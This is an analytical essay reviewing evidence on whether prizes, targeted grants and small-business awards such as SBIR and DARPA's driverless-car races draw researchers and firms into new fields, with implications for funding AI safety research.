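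Sigurdson also studied research direction and concluded that a contest can help a field learn which ideas work. Challenge Works gives the example of the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a vehicle's position from noisy sensor readings. The method was already decades old by 2005, and the race gave it a public test in the desert.

A 31 percent increase in coauthors is a good result for a sponsor, but it measures steering only indirectly. Someone can gain coauthors and still stop working on robots. People who sign up for a team contest may also be more sociable than colleagues with the same publication record, although comparing each group with its own past corrects for some of this difference. And anyone who left the university to build driverless cars full time at a company, and stopped publishing, would appear to have lost all their collaborators.

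### More rivals, more cash and the choice to compete

Large prizes are hard to study because they are rare and each one is different. The company TopCoder runs thousands of programming contests with small prizes and scores them all in a similar way.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani used 9,661 of these contests to study how the number of rivals affects results. According to Challenge Works, they found that the average entrant did worse as the field grew, as the raffle model in the previous section would predict. But a bigger field also made one outstanding entry more likely. On routine problems, the loss of effort outweighed this advantage. Adding rivals improved the results when problems drew on several areas of knowledge and nobody knew in advance which approach would work.

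So the theorists' advice to have two contestants was right for only some problems. A small field might work better in a contest to fix known types of software flaw, and a large one in a contest to detect deception in a language model. The contests studied weren't an experiment, though. The number of rivals depended partly on who found the problem attractive, and the researchers had to adjust for that statistically.

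Williams describes an experiment that Boudreau and Lakhani ran on TopCoder in 2011. More than 500 elite programmers spent ten days on a problem from NASA's life sciences directorate. Some could choose whether to compete or work in a team, and others could not. Separately, the researchers offered some groups a $1,000 cash prize and others a prize without cash. Letting people choose nearly doubled performance, and so did the cash. The cash had more effect on the most skilled programmers, who had a better chance of winning it.

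This is the cleanest evidence in the literature that cash makes contestants perform better. It seems to conflict with the account of medals, but the two can be reconciled because a farm machinery maker got most of the benefit of a prize from customers. A programmer who spends ten days on a NASA problem has no customers to impress, so $1,000 is a larger part of the reward.

In the TopCoder experiment, people who liked contests did much better in them than people who were put into them. A sponsor who judges a contest by its keen entrants will therefore overestimate how well the same format would work for everyone else. Some good researchers dislike competing, and a bigger prize may do little to motivate them. The experiment also can't show whether prizes move people between fields, because the participants were already programmers and the task was to write code.

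There is better evidence that contests reach outsiders. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues studied 166 scientific problems that company laboratories had failed to solve and posted to an open network. Outsiders solved about 30 percent of them. Challenge Works reports that the people most likely to succeed came from fields far from the problem. Sponsors hope to bring such people into a field, but they stay only for one problem. A chemist can solve a toxicology problem over a few weekends without leaving chemistry.

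In *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons asked whether paying only the winner produces the right mix of effort and risk. They randomly assigned entrants in a software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten smaller prizes with the same total. About a third of the entrants in each group submitted something, and the average quality was similar. Judges rated teams' proposals about 25 percent more novel under the single prize, but novelty did not differ for people working alone.

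That supports winner-takes-all prizes for a sponsor who wants unusual ideas. But Kudymowa and colleagues put participation at 184 people, which implies only about 60 proposals, and even fewer from teams.

A sponsor who wants entrants to come back has a reason to split the prize money among more of them. The same review describes a study of 260 contests and an online experiment by Hofstetter and colleagues, who also found that a single prize produced more novelty within one contest. In successive contests, however, people who had won nothing in the first put less effort into the next and had less innovative ideas. Since most entrants in a winner-takes-all contest win nothing, this is a serious drawback for anyone trying to build a field.

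### What entrants spend, and what they want

Advocates of prizes often cite how much entrants spend for each dollar of prize money. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft, and Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total. If every team had the same chance of winning, the average team spent nearly $4 million for expected winnings of $385,000.

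In the raffle model, total spending never exceeds the prize. Teams that together spend ten times the prize have either badly overrated their chances or want something besides the money. Fiona Murray of MIT and three colleagues found plenty of other motives when they studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for cars that could go more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They interviewed teams and organisers, watched the events and surveyed the entrants several times.

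MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the contest began with 111 teams and 136 vehicles. The entrants included start-ups, university groups, families and high-school teams, and most of the money came from team members and their friends and relatives. Three teams each spent more than they could have won. When asked why they had entered, people mentioned publicity, new markets and fun, and for many of them winning wasn't much of a motive.

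In the economic models, a sponsor only has to set a target and a prize sum. The organisers of the contest Murray studied had to do much more. They split it into two divisions and added two races after teams had already committed under the old rules. They also had to stage public events, because entrants had joined partly for the publicity. Murray complains that governments fund whole agencies to administer grants but assume that prizes need no administration. One expert quoted by Kudymowa and colleagues estimates that a $50,000 prize might cost $500,000 a year or more to run properly. Prestige may therefore be a cheaper incentive than cash only if someone other than the sponsor pays for the publicity.

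Murray's findings should partly reassure a sponsor who can't match industry salaries. But a family that builds a car for fun at weekends keeps its income, while the AI contests discussed earlier require full-time work for a year or two. Enjoyment won't cover entrants' living costs for that long.

The spending ratios are unreliable. Kudymowa and colleagues list figures from 2 to 50 and say that they haven't vetted them. For the Ansari X Prize alone, they cite one source that implies a ratio of 10 and another that gives 40. They also say that developing machines for the English agricultural prizes cost three times the prize money. This looks like a misreading, since the figure in Brunt and colleagues' draft compares the prize with the sale price of one finished machine, and designing a new reaper must have cost far more than buying one. Kudymowa and colleagues guess that the ratio for a typical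 large prize is between 2 and 10. They suspect that the published figures lean towards successes because nobody writes up failed contests.

A high ratio isn't necessarily good, either. Suppose ten teams each spend $1 million on a $1 million prize and all design nearly the same battery. The sponsor can report ten dollars of private investment for every dollar of its own, but the $10 million has produced only one design. If the teams had tried ten different designs, the money would have been much better spent, but the ratio would be the same. Murray told MIT News that economists are horrified by the duplication, but that a sponsor who doesn't know what the solution looks like may not mind it. The TopCoder data support this for difficult problems.

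The ratio of spending to prize money also counts money that people would have spent anyway. Kay studied the Ansari prize alongside a smaller contest for rocket-powered lunar landers, in which a $2 million purse drew about $20 million of spending. According to Challenge Works's summary, the Ansari prize sped up work already under way, while the lander contest started work in a niche where there had been none. Both have a ratio of about ten, but a far larger share of the lander spending probably happened because of the prize.

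Duplicated work is less wasteful for a sponsor who wants to bring people into a field, because ten teams that build the same battery also train ten teams of battery engineers. But the sponsor needs to know whether they were already battery engineers, which a spending ratio doesn't measure. Kay's account of who entered is more useful. Of the 26 Ansari teams, 18 came from outside the usual aerospace industry, and some of the lander teams included people from software who brought their own way of working. This is good evidence that newcomers entered despite a real technical barrier, though it doesn't show how many of those programmers were still building rockets five years later.

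### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan has studied three centuries of prizes and thinks their advocates cite the wrong examples. In a 2015 article that Challenge Works summarises, Khan argues that judges were often arbitrary, biased and secretive, and that patents worked better because they left the market to determine an invention's value. Khan also found that competitors in almost all contests put in more time and money than the prize was worth. Khan sees this as waste, while advocates of prizes see it as leverage.

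The famous longitude prize fits Khan's argument rather well. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but he then spent years disputing the conditions and received part of the money only in 1773. An inventor who read about this would have had good reason to value the next government prize at less than its stated amount.

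Part of this criticism applies less to modern prizes, because Khan is comparing prizes with patents. Almost nobody now proposes to replace one with the other, and most large contests let the winner keep the patent. Khan accepts that prizes can help where markets fail, and that they can also help by drawing attention to a neglected issue or signaling quality. AI safety research arguably fits all three cases. But Kudymowa and colleagues looked in Khan's 2020 book for the examples behind these cases and couldn't find them.

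The complaint about judges is harder to answer. Kudymowa and colleagues think that good design can probably deal with most of the risks, and the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions are an example. The Society's engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough. Judges tested reapers on working farms and kept the public out until they had finished. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry was good enough, including one by the famous American maker Cyrus McCormick. McCormick won the next year with a better machine. Established manufacturers complained that the system encouraged newcomers, roughly the opposite of the favouritism Khan describes.

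The trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, and Brunt and colleagues name the expense as a major reason the Society later held fewer of them. The trials also relied on measurements, such as the pull of a plough, and a panel judging essays on AI deception has nothing comparable to measure.

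## Do grants change what researchers and small firms work on?

Grants can move established scientists into a new field, but this is expensive, and the scientists tend to return to their old fields when the money runs out. Grants still ought to do better than the English farming prizes, which had no detectable effect on whether inventors changed category, because grants pay people while they learn a new field and prizes mostly don't.

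### The price of a change in direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. It usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, which set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as opioid abuse therapy or brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

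Myers first measured how far each scientist would have to move, by comparing the text of a call with the scientist's earlier publications. The measure comes from the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. For two documents a and b, it is

Sim(a, b) = Σ wⱼ(a) × wⱼ(b)

where wⱼ is the weight of topic j in a document and the sum runs over all topics. A topic gets more weight if the document mentions it often and if few other documents mention it at all. Two papers that keep mentioning Zika virus get a high score, and two that keep mentioning patients don't.

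Myers then looked at who applied. In the model, a scientist's chance of entering a call is

F(s) + G(p) + δn + other factors

where s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money set aside, and n is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Suppose that an extra $1 million raises the chance of entry by as much as a small gain in similarity does. Then $1 million is what it takes to make up for losing that much similarity. Dividing one effect by the other gives a price for changing direction, without asking anyone what they would accept.

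A topic that appeals to one scientist for some unrecorded reason will appeal to others too, so counting the actual rivals would make it look as if having more rivals attracts entrants. Myers instead used a predicted number of rivals, the sum of every other scientist's estimated chance of entering.

The data cover 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, and the scientist applied in about one in 1,800 of them. In one version of the estimates in the Myers appendix, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity between the scientist and the call raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, more than three times the average rate. The same increase in the money on offer raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. Most of the response came from scientists who were already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile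 of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The appendix illustrates these distances with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be a project at the average distance. Myers estimates that the virologist would want four times the expected grant funding to choose the DNA vaccine project over the dengue one, though most outsiders would hardly consider the DNA vaccine a change of subject.

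Myers estimates that to make a larger change of 30 percent in the content of their work, scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million, which is more than any of NIH's common grants pays. If the $4 million is an average over winning and losing, a scientist with an even chance of success would need an award of about $8 million. A typical targeted call couldn't fund this even if it gave all its money to one applicant.

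Yet Myers also says that changes of 30 percent are common in the data, and most of those scientists can't have received anything like $4 million for them. Presumably many wanted to change anyway, or found it unusually easy. The $4 million is closer to the average price of moving a scientist than to the lowest price. This matters a lot to a funder, because a call doesn't have to attract the average scientist. Myers counts about 140,000 potential entrants, and a targeted call in the data drew around 25 applications.

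The estimate may also be too high. NIH staff told Myers that the agency uses targeted calls for topics on which it has no active grants, and some of these topics probably lack grants because scientists find them unappealing. If NIH offers more money for unappealing topics, scientists will look less responsive to money than they really are. Every scientist in the data could also apply for an ordinary NIH grant on a topic of their choice, so it should take less money to move someone in a field where their current topic is hard to fund.

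Targeted grants can still be good value. NIH's first-year awards under these calls were only 8 or 9 percent larger than its ordinary awards in the same research area, and Myers found that the applicants may have been productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. But a premium that small could only have persuaded scientists to change their research topics slightly.

### After the money stops

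Myers tested whether winning a grant changed scientists' work by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose odds of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. This comes close to assigning grants at random. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

British data support the same conclusion. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched scientists who had grants on themes chosen by the funder with scientists who had grants for their own ideas, 10,475 in all. Themed grants were associated with larger changes in research interests, but both groups tended to return towards their old interests when the funding ended.

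Other studies don't find even the temporary difference. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* covers grants in Norway and Switzerland. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the scientists' overall work shifted gradually, and about as much as it did under ordinary grants. A professor with several projects can do what the funder asked in one of them without changing the others.

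In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared applicants to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research with similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but those who lost moved about as much as those who won.

*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), the working-paper version, reports that the foundation received 1,234 applications to 21 calls and funded 152 of them. In the five years after a call, unsuccessful applicants moved towards its topic by 11.6 percent of a standard deviation more than comparable non-applicants. Funded applicants moved no further towards the topic than unsuccessful ones.

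Perhaps writing an application changes people's interests. They read up on the topic, find collaborators and make a plan, which they may pursue with money from somewhere else. If so, calls for applications are a very cheap way to steer researchers, since the foundation moved about eight applicants for every grant it paid for. But scientists who have just become interested in a topic are also more likely to apply for money to study it, and they would have moved toward it without a call. Before the calls, applicants' work had not been moving toward the calls' topics faster than the matched scientists' work, which counts a little against this second explanation. But people's interests can change before their publications do, and Mancuso and Broström say they haven't separated the two explanations.

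These studies disagree partly because they compare different people. Myers's comparison of grant winners with losers is the most convincing evidence about cause, so targeted grants probably shift research while the money lasts. None of the studies finds that winning a grant permanently changes a scientist's direction.

### What carries over to AI

The $4 million figure is not a good estimate for AI safety, because part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment. Myers notes that single pieces routinely cost more than $100,000. In AI, the chips that train a language model can also test it for deception, and cloud companies rent them by the hour. Someone who finds flaws in web browsers can use many of the same tools to look for flaws in the software around a language model.

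Only about a fifth of the targeted-call applicants Myers studied counted as new investigators, and most had spent years building up a speciality. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has much less to give up, so a funder of alignment research could probably recruit more people for the same money by paying students than by trying to persuade professors to switch fields. The students would take longer to become useful, though.

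Pay can make AI researchers harder to redirect with grants than scientists funded by the NIH. An NIH grant pays for a laboratory, and the scientist usually keeps the same job with or without it. Many AI researchers could work at a company instead, so a grant has to make up for a lower salary as well as the trouble of switching. For someone earning $400,000 a year, the lost salary may well matter more.

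Closeness to the topic probably matters more than money in AI too, at least among established researchers. If so, a funder should look first at neighbouring fields. Besides money, gatekeepers may also keep researchers from changing fields. Myers cites research by Azoulay and colleagues in which scientists moved into a neighbouring field after untimely deaths there, apparently because fewer gatekeepers were left.

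Almost no funder pays scientists directly to change research direction. Myers wrote that they knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. The NIH Katz award is now one exception. NIH requires applicants, who must be early-career scientists, to propose a change in research direction and forbids them to submit preliminary data. The ban on data is sensible because someone who already has data on a topic has already moved to it. AI safety funders could copy both rules without much trouble.

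### What small-business awards do for firms

Small firms might be easier to redirect than professors, since a young company often has no settled speciality. The main American evidence comes from the SBIR programme, which has three phases. A firm first applies for a Phase 1 award, usually about $150,000, to test an idea. About nine months later, winners can apply for a Phase 2 award of about $1 million to develop it. Phase 3 is the move to market or into government use, which SBIR's reserved research money doesn't fund.

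Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied SBIR awards at the US Department of Energy using officials' rankings of the applicants in each competition from 1995 to 2013. Suppose officials rank twelve firms and can fund three. The firms in third and fourth place are probably much alike, so if the third-placed firms do far better over many competitions, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It works here because the officials who ranked the firms didn't choose where the cutoff would fall.

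A Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, according to an earlier draft by Howell, and more than two-thirds of the gain came within two years. A hundred awards would cost $15 million and lead to about nine more firms with venture capital, or roughly $1.7 million per additional firm. The National Academies estimated that patents, weighted by how often later patents cite them, rose by 30 percent or more. Revenue and survival also improved.

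The money seems to have helped by paying for prototypes, and it helped most where firms were short of cash. Howell thinks the results probably aren't explained by investors treating an award as a sign of quality. Howell's slides for the National Academies show larger effects on venture funding for young firms, firms without patents, and hardware firms. That is a little discouraging for AI security, where most start-ups write software and the good ones can probably find investors already.

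In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the Phase 2 award had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents. The slides describe that increase as a doubling, but only for first-time winners. Either way, it is a poor return on an award nearly seven times as large as Phase 1. Almost 40 percent of Phase 1 winners, disproportionately those that had raised venture capital, never applied for Phase 2. Phase 2 rules required firms to keep their business strategy and stay no more than half owned by investors.

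The Energy Department's rule about strategy apparently drove away many of the firms that investors liked best. A funder trying to keep firms working on a problem might well write the same rule.

These results show that grants lead to work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but not that any firm changed what it worked on. A company with an idea for a better solar panel applied for money to build it, and the award let it go ahead.

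### Asking for a product or asking for ideas

The Air Force's SBIR programme is a better test of steering because it ran two kinds of competition. In the conventional kind, officials described the product they wanted in detail, such as a durable, conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 they also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

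Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared winners and losers near the cutoff within each kind of competition. Winning an open award increased a firm's chances of getting venture capital and of having the military adopt its technology, measured by later defence contracts from outside SBIR. It also led to more patents and more original ones. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes. This was also true from 2003 to 2017, before the open competitions existed, so the lack of effect wasn't just due to the best firms moving to the new format.

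The open competitions attracted more start-ups and fewer established defence contractors than the conventional ones, but this doesn't fully explain why open awards had a larger effect on innovation. The effect was still larger among firms that applied to both kinds of competition. Winning a conventional award also increased innovation when the topic was less specific than usual.

The later defence contracts are the best evidence so far that a grant can bring newcomers into a field and keep them there. Many winners of the open competitions had little history with the military, and some were still selling to it after the award. They probably stayed because the Air Force let them bring technology they were already developing for other customers, which spared them most of the difficulty of changing direction that Myers found among scientists.

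The format that worked best gave up most of the control over direction, which is a drawback for a funder with a particular problem in mind. If an agency invites any idea that might help AI security, some firms will relabel the product they already sell. The Air Force had some protection against this because a relabelled product that was no use to the military wouldn't win further contracts, but much of AI safety has no such buyer.

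Patents and venture capital are also an unfair test of some conventional awards. If a firm delivers a good replacement for silver paint, the Air Force has what it paid for, even if no investor funds the firm. A sponsor that knows exactly what it needs may be right to specify it. DARPA's small-business awards for the AI Cyber Challenge were closer to conventional awards, since every firm had to work towards the same sort of system.

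A middle course seems best for AI safety, with calls that name a problem, such as detecting when a model is hiding its abilities, and let applicants choose the method and the product. The result for less specific conventional topics somewhat supports this, although those topics came from a military programme and were still fairly narrow.

### Firms that live on awards

Critics of SBIR commonly complain about "SBIR mills", companies that win award after award and never sell much to anyone else. There is good evidence for this complaint. In both Energy Department and Air Force data, Howell found signs that awards to larger firms with many previous wins displaced private investment. An earlier version of the Air Force study by Howell and colleagues found that a conventional award raised a firm's chance of winning further SBIR contracts from the Defense Department but did nothing for innovation.

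Older studies fit this pattern. According to slides from the National Academies, Lerner found in a 1999 paper that firms that won SBIR awards in the mid-1980s grew faster than similar firms, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with plenty of venture capital. Wallsten compared 367 winners with 90 rejected firms from the early 1990s and found that the awards had no effect on employment and crowded out the firms' own research spending.

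The usual reply is that some of these firms are doing what the government wants. Congress created SBIR partly to use small firms for federal research, and an agency that needs an unusual sensor every few years may value a dependable supplier. Such a firm will look bad in a study that measures success by venture capital, because it never wanted any. The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why the Air Force's conventional awards didn't lead to more defence contracts outside SBIR, which a valued supplier would presumably win.

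Repeat winners look better if the goal is to build a field. A company that depends on AI security awards for ten years keeps its engineers on AI security for that time, which is more than most of the grants to scientists achieved. But the company stays only while the money lasts, so its staff could leave the field as soon as a programme ends. Each award to a repeat winner is also one that a newcomer didn't get, and the awards do most for newcomers.

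Congress has made a modest attempt to limit repeat applications. According to the Congressional Research Service, each agency must cap the number of proposals a firm can submit in a year, starting with fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The agency can set the cap per topic, per solicitation or for the whole year. A yearly cap could seriously hurt a company that submits dozens of proposals, but a per-topic cap would barely affect it, because it could still apply to every topic. The agency can also ask for permission to waive the per-topic cap.

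### The lapse and what followed

The caps were part of the deal that ended the SBIR lapse that began in September 2025. The Senate passed the bill on 3 March 2026 and the House on 17 March, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), and President Trump signed it on 13 April. The programme is now authorised until 30 September 2031, and the University of Washington describes this as the longest extension in the programme's history.

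The new law also expands security screening. Agencies must now reject a firm if it poses a security risk through links to a company on certain government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. An AI start-up with foreign investors has reason to check for such links before it spends weeks on a proposal.

Before the lapse, a paper from the Senate Small Business Committee predicted that about 1,500 small firms would lose more than $1.2 billion in NIH funding if it happened. That forecast doesn't show how many engineers and scientists actually left. A firm with other customers could probably wait six months, but one that depended on its next award might have had to lay people off, and some of them won't have come back.

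### Do any studies follow the people?

A few studies address this question, mostly in universities. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of what happens to laboratory staff when NIH funding is interrupted. In laboratories with only one major NIH grant, an interruption led staff to leave universities, and their relative earnings fell by 20 percent. In laboratories with more than one grant, an interruption had no measurable effect, presumably because the head of the laboratory could move money between grants.

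The fall in earnings suggests that these people weren't leaving for better jobs in industry. AI researchers might well leave for such jobs, so an AI safety group could lose even more of its staff after the same interruption. A funder that wants people to stay should probably worry about gaps between grants at least as much as about the size of each grant.

Howell and four colleagues followed individuals on a larger scale, linking everyone employed on grants at 22 universities to US tax records, patents and publications. When federal funding fell, a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up nearly halved, while the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. Publications also fell, especially of basic research. This was partly because companies replaced some of the lost federal money and used contracts to keep control of the results. The source of the money therefore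 changed what people did, although the study doesn't show whether they changed topics. If a company pays for safety research that a government has stopped funding, other laboratories may never see the results.

Howell and J. David Brown found that small firms that won SBIR awards used part of the money to pay their employees more, especially those who had been there longest. Cash-poor firms seem to have persuaded people to accept low pay early on in return for more later, and the award let the firms keep that promise. The raises may well help a firm retain its staff, but some of the money rewards people who already worked there.

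None of these studies counts how many people a grant brought in from another field. Tax records could help, because they show where each person worked before and after the grant. Researchers could compare the staff of firms just above and just below an SBIR cutoff, counting how many came from another industry and how many of those were still in the new one five years later.

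## What did DARPA's robot vehicle contests do for the people who entered?

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles in 2004, 2005 and 2007 launched several famous careers, mostly for people who were already roboticists, though some newcomers also did well. The races are useful here because, unlike most of the prizes discussed so far, they left a public record of where some entrants went to work and who paid them.

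### Two races in the desert

Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA found that only a few research groups were working on the problem, and that their vehicles were often very slow. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, provided it finished in under ten hours. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists three goals, two of which were to get more researchers working on driverless ground vehicles and to attract talented people who wouldn't normally work on a defence problem.

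The rules suited those goals. Government organisations couldn't enter, and teams couldn't spend federal money on their vehicles. DARPA's *Rules* included no second prize and no promise of a later contract, so entrants bore the whole cost.

DARPA received 106 applications and used technical papers, site visits and a test course to cut the field to 15 vehicles. None finished the race, so DARPA did not award the $1 million prize. Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team got furthest, at 7.4 miles, and a high-school team's vehicle hit a wall in the start area. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, said afterwards that "it didn't matter to us if anybody completed the course", because the aim was to spark interest, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). Tether had a reason to play down the result, but DARPA did double the prize and run the race again.

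For the 2005 race, DARPA (2006) reported 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams. Staff watched five-minute videos of the vehicles, visited 118 teams and invited 43 to a semifinal. Teams received no money for passing these stages. Of the 23 vehicles in the final, five completed the 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's team won the $2 million prize in just under seven hours, about 11 minutes ahead of Carnegie Mellon.

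Most entrants must have had reasons other than the prize money for taking part. The 43 semifinal teams had more than 1,000 members, so the $2 million prize averaged less than $2,000 a person. According to The Register (2006), the most successful teams built vehicles that cost well over $1 million and relied heavily on donated equipment. Stanford's winning team had about 50 people, including researchers from a Volkswagen laboratory, who led the work on the car, and employees of a venture capital firm, who handled publicity and fundraising. An equal split of the prize would have given each member only about $40,000.

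DARPA also spent about $7.8 million running the 2005 race, not counting the prize, or nearly $4 for every dollar the winner received.

### Who came back

DARPA's lists of teams give a rough measure of how many entrants persisted. Only 35 of the 2004 applicants, about a third, applied again in 2005. Every team that had qualified for the 2004 final returned and was among the 43 semifinalists in 2005, but fewer than one in four of the teams that had failed to qualify applied again.

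That pattern has at least two explanations. A team that has reached a final already has a working vehicle and sponsors, so it costs less to carry on. The best teams were also probably the most enthusiastic from the start. The lists may overstate how many people stayed, because a team can keep its name while most of its members leave.

They are even less useful for showing how many entrants came from outside robotics. DARPA reported that many members of the 2004 teams had never worked on driverless ground vehicles, but gave no number. It also cited 450 television segments and 45 million website hits as evidence that it had met its goals for attracting people. The 160 new teams in 2005 were new to the contest, but some may have been building robots for years.

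### Paying teams before the race

The Urban Challenge of 2007 moved the race to mock city streets, where vehicles had to cover 60 miles in under six hours while obeying traffic laws. DARPA (2006) announced two ways to enter. A team could apply with a proposal for up to $1 million in development money, in exchange for giving the government limited rights to use the technology. Or it could enter at its own expense, and would receive $50,000 for reaching the semifinal and another $100,000 for reaching the final.

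Then DARPA's authority to pay cash prizes lapsed, and DARPA planned to give the winners trophies instead. The Princeton team, which had no development money, wondered in PAVE's *Eleven Teams Receive Track A Grants, Prize Authority Revoked* how this would affect the number of entrants. The deadline for teams without development money was 13 October 2006. By early December the Pentagon had approved cash prizes again, worth $2 million, $1 million and $500,000.

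The self-funded teams presumably applied when only trophies were on offer. Even so, 53 teams, including those with development money, remained in the competition the following summer. That was fewer than half the number DARPA had visited in 2005, but city driving was a much harder task. This fits the evidence from the English farming shows, where inventors seemed to care more about winning than about the size of the prize.

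The payments for reaching the semifinal and final seem to be missing from a spending ledger that DARPA released in 2026. The ledger has a single entry of $3.5 million, which exactly matches the three main prizes combined.

According to the ledger, DARPA awarded the eleven funded teams $10.7 million, three times the prize money, though it later took back half of Raytheon's $1 million. Six of the teams were universities, three were large companies (Honeywell, Raytheon and the truck maker Oshkosh) and two were small firms. One of the small firms, the Golem Group, had covered 5 miles in 2004 and 22 miles in 2005. It received $1 million but did not reach the 2007 final.

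Seven of the eleven funded teams reached that final, compared with four of the at least 25 semifinalists without development money. Six vehicles finished, five of them from funded teams. Carnegie Mellon won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech, as MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported. The grants probably helped, but DARPA had chosen the recipients for their proposals, and several would have been favourites anyway. The money also favoured established organisations, a drawback in a contest meant to find new people.

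### The roboticists

Google started its driverless-car project in 2009. In its announcement the next year, quoted in *What Google’s driving at*, the company said it had hired "some of the very best engineers from the DARPA Challenges" and named three of them. Chris Urmson had been technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, Mike Montemerlo had led the software work on Stanford's winning car in 2005, and Anthony Levandowski had built a self-driving motorcycle that never completed a DARPA course.

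Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, ran the project. According to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010), it had roughly 15 members, eight of whom had worked or studied at Carnegie Mellon. At least six of the eight had taught or studied robotics there. Montemerlo had finished a doctorate in robotics in 2003, before the first race, and Urmson was a graduate student at the institute when the Pentagon announced that race. Some of the eight may not have worked on a contest vehicle, so they shouldn't all be counted as products of the races.

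These people kept working on driverless vehicles. Six years after Google's self-driving car project began, Urmson was still at Google and by then running the project, according to Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015). He later co-founded Aurora, another driverless-vehicle company. New Equipment Digest reports that many other contest engineers started companies in the field.

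Uber, the ride-hailing company, hired on a larger scale. In February 2015 Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced that its staff and students would partner with Uber on mapping and vehicle safety. Within months Uber had hired 40 people from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which employed just over 100. It offered some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Fortune (2015). Each of those offers was worth several times an equal share of Stanford's prize.

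The news reports are weaker evidence than Google's list because none of them included how many of the 40 had worked on a contest vehicle. The centre built robots for DARPA contests, and its entry in a later contest, for disaster robots, came third that June. But it had also done years of other robotics research, and Uber might well have gone to Pittsburgh even if DARPA had never held a race.

### The outsiders

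In a 2012 speech quoted by Defense Media Network, the prize advocate Tom Kalil argued that prizes reach beyond the "usual suspects". The vehicle races did that at least a few times. A team from an insurance company near New Orleans finished fourth in 2005, 37 minutes behind Stanford. Carnegie Mellon was the only other university to beat it. The team didn't reach the final two years later.

Team DAD, from the audio company Velodyne, had more lasting influence on the field than most of the teams that beat it. Its vehicle got stuck on a rock after 6 miles in 2004 and broke down after 26 miles in 2005. But for the second race the team had built a rotating sensor with 64 lasers, which measured the distance to objects all around the vehicle. In *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*, Urmson credits Velodyne's sensor with a precision that had been difficult, if not impossible, to achieve in real time.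 The Carnegie Mellon car that won in 2007 carried a revolving laser sensor, and Google's first cars used the same kind.

Kyle Vogt took part in the 2004 race as a student, then helped start the video-streaming business that became Twitch, and co-founded the driverless-car company Cruise in 2013. A survey five years after the race would have counted Vogt as having left the field, so a sponsor that surveys entrants only once may miss some of its eventual successes.

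These stories all trace a well-known person's career back to a race. More than 1,000 people took part in the 2005 semifinal alone, so there could be a few dozen successful careers whether most entrants stayed in the field or few did. Sigurdson's study of the 2005 race had a comparison group but covered only scientists who published, so it would have missed most of the insurance company's team.

### Did the races create the driverless-car industry?

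Urmson's history of the field makes a good case that the races mattered. Much of the research on driving on roads faded after a successful demonstration in 1997. Research money shifted towards the military, and car makers worked slowly on aids for human drivers. Urmson writes that the announcement of the DARPA races "reenergized" the researchers. Urmson has also recalled that the consensus among roboticists in 2003 was that the desert course was too hard, yet five vehicles had completed a desert course two and a half years later.

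The technical link to Google is also clear, because its cars combined detailed maps with laser sensors, radar and machine learning, all of which the contest teams had tested in public. The races must also have made hiring easier. A company that knew little about robotics could see from the results who was able to build a complete, working vehicle, which is hard to judge from research papers. Urmson isn't a neutral witness, since he won one of the races and then ran Google's project, but Google's choice of engineers supports his account.

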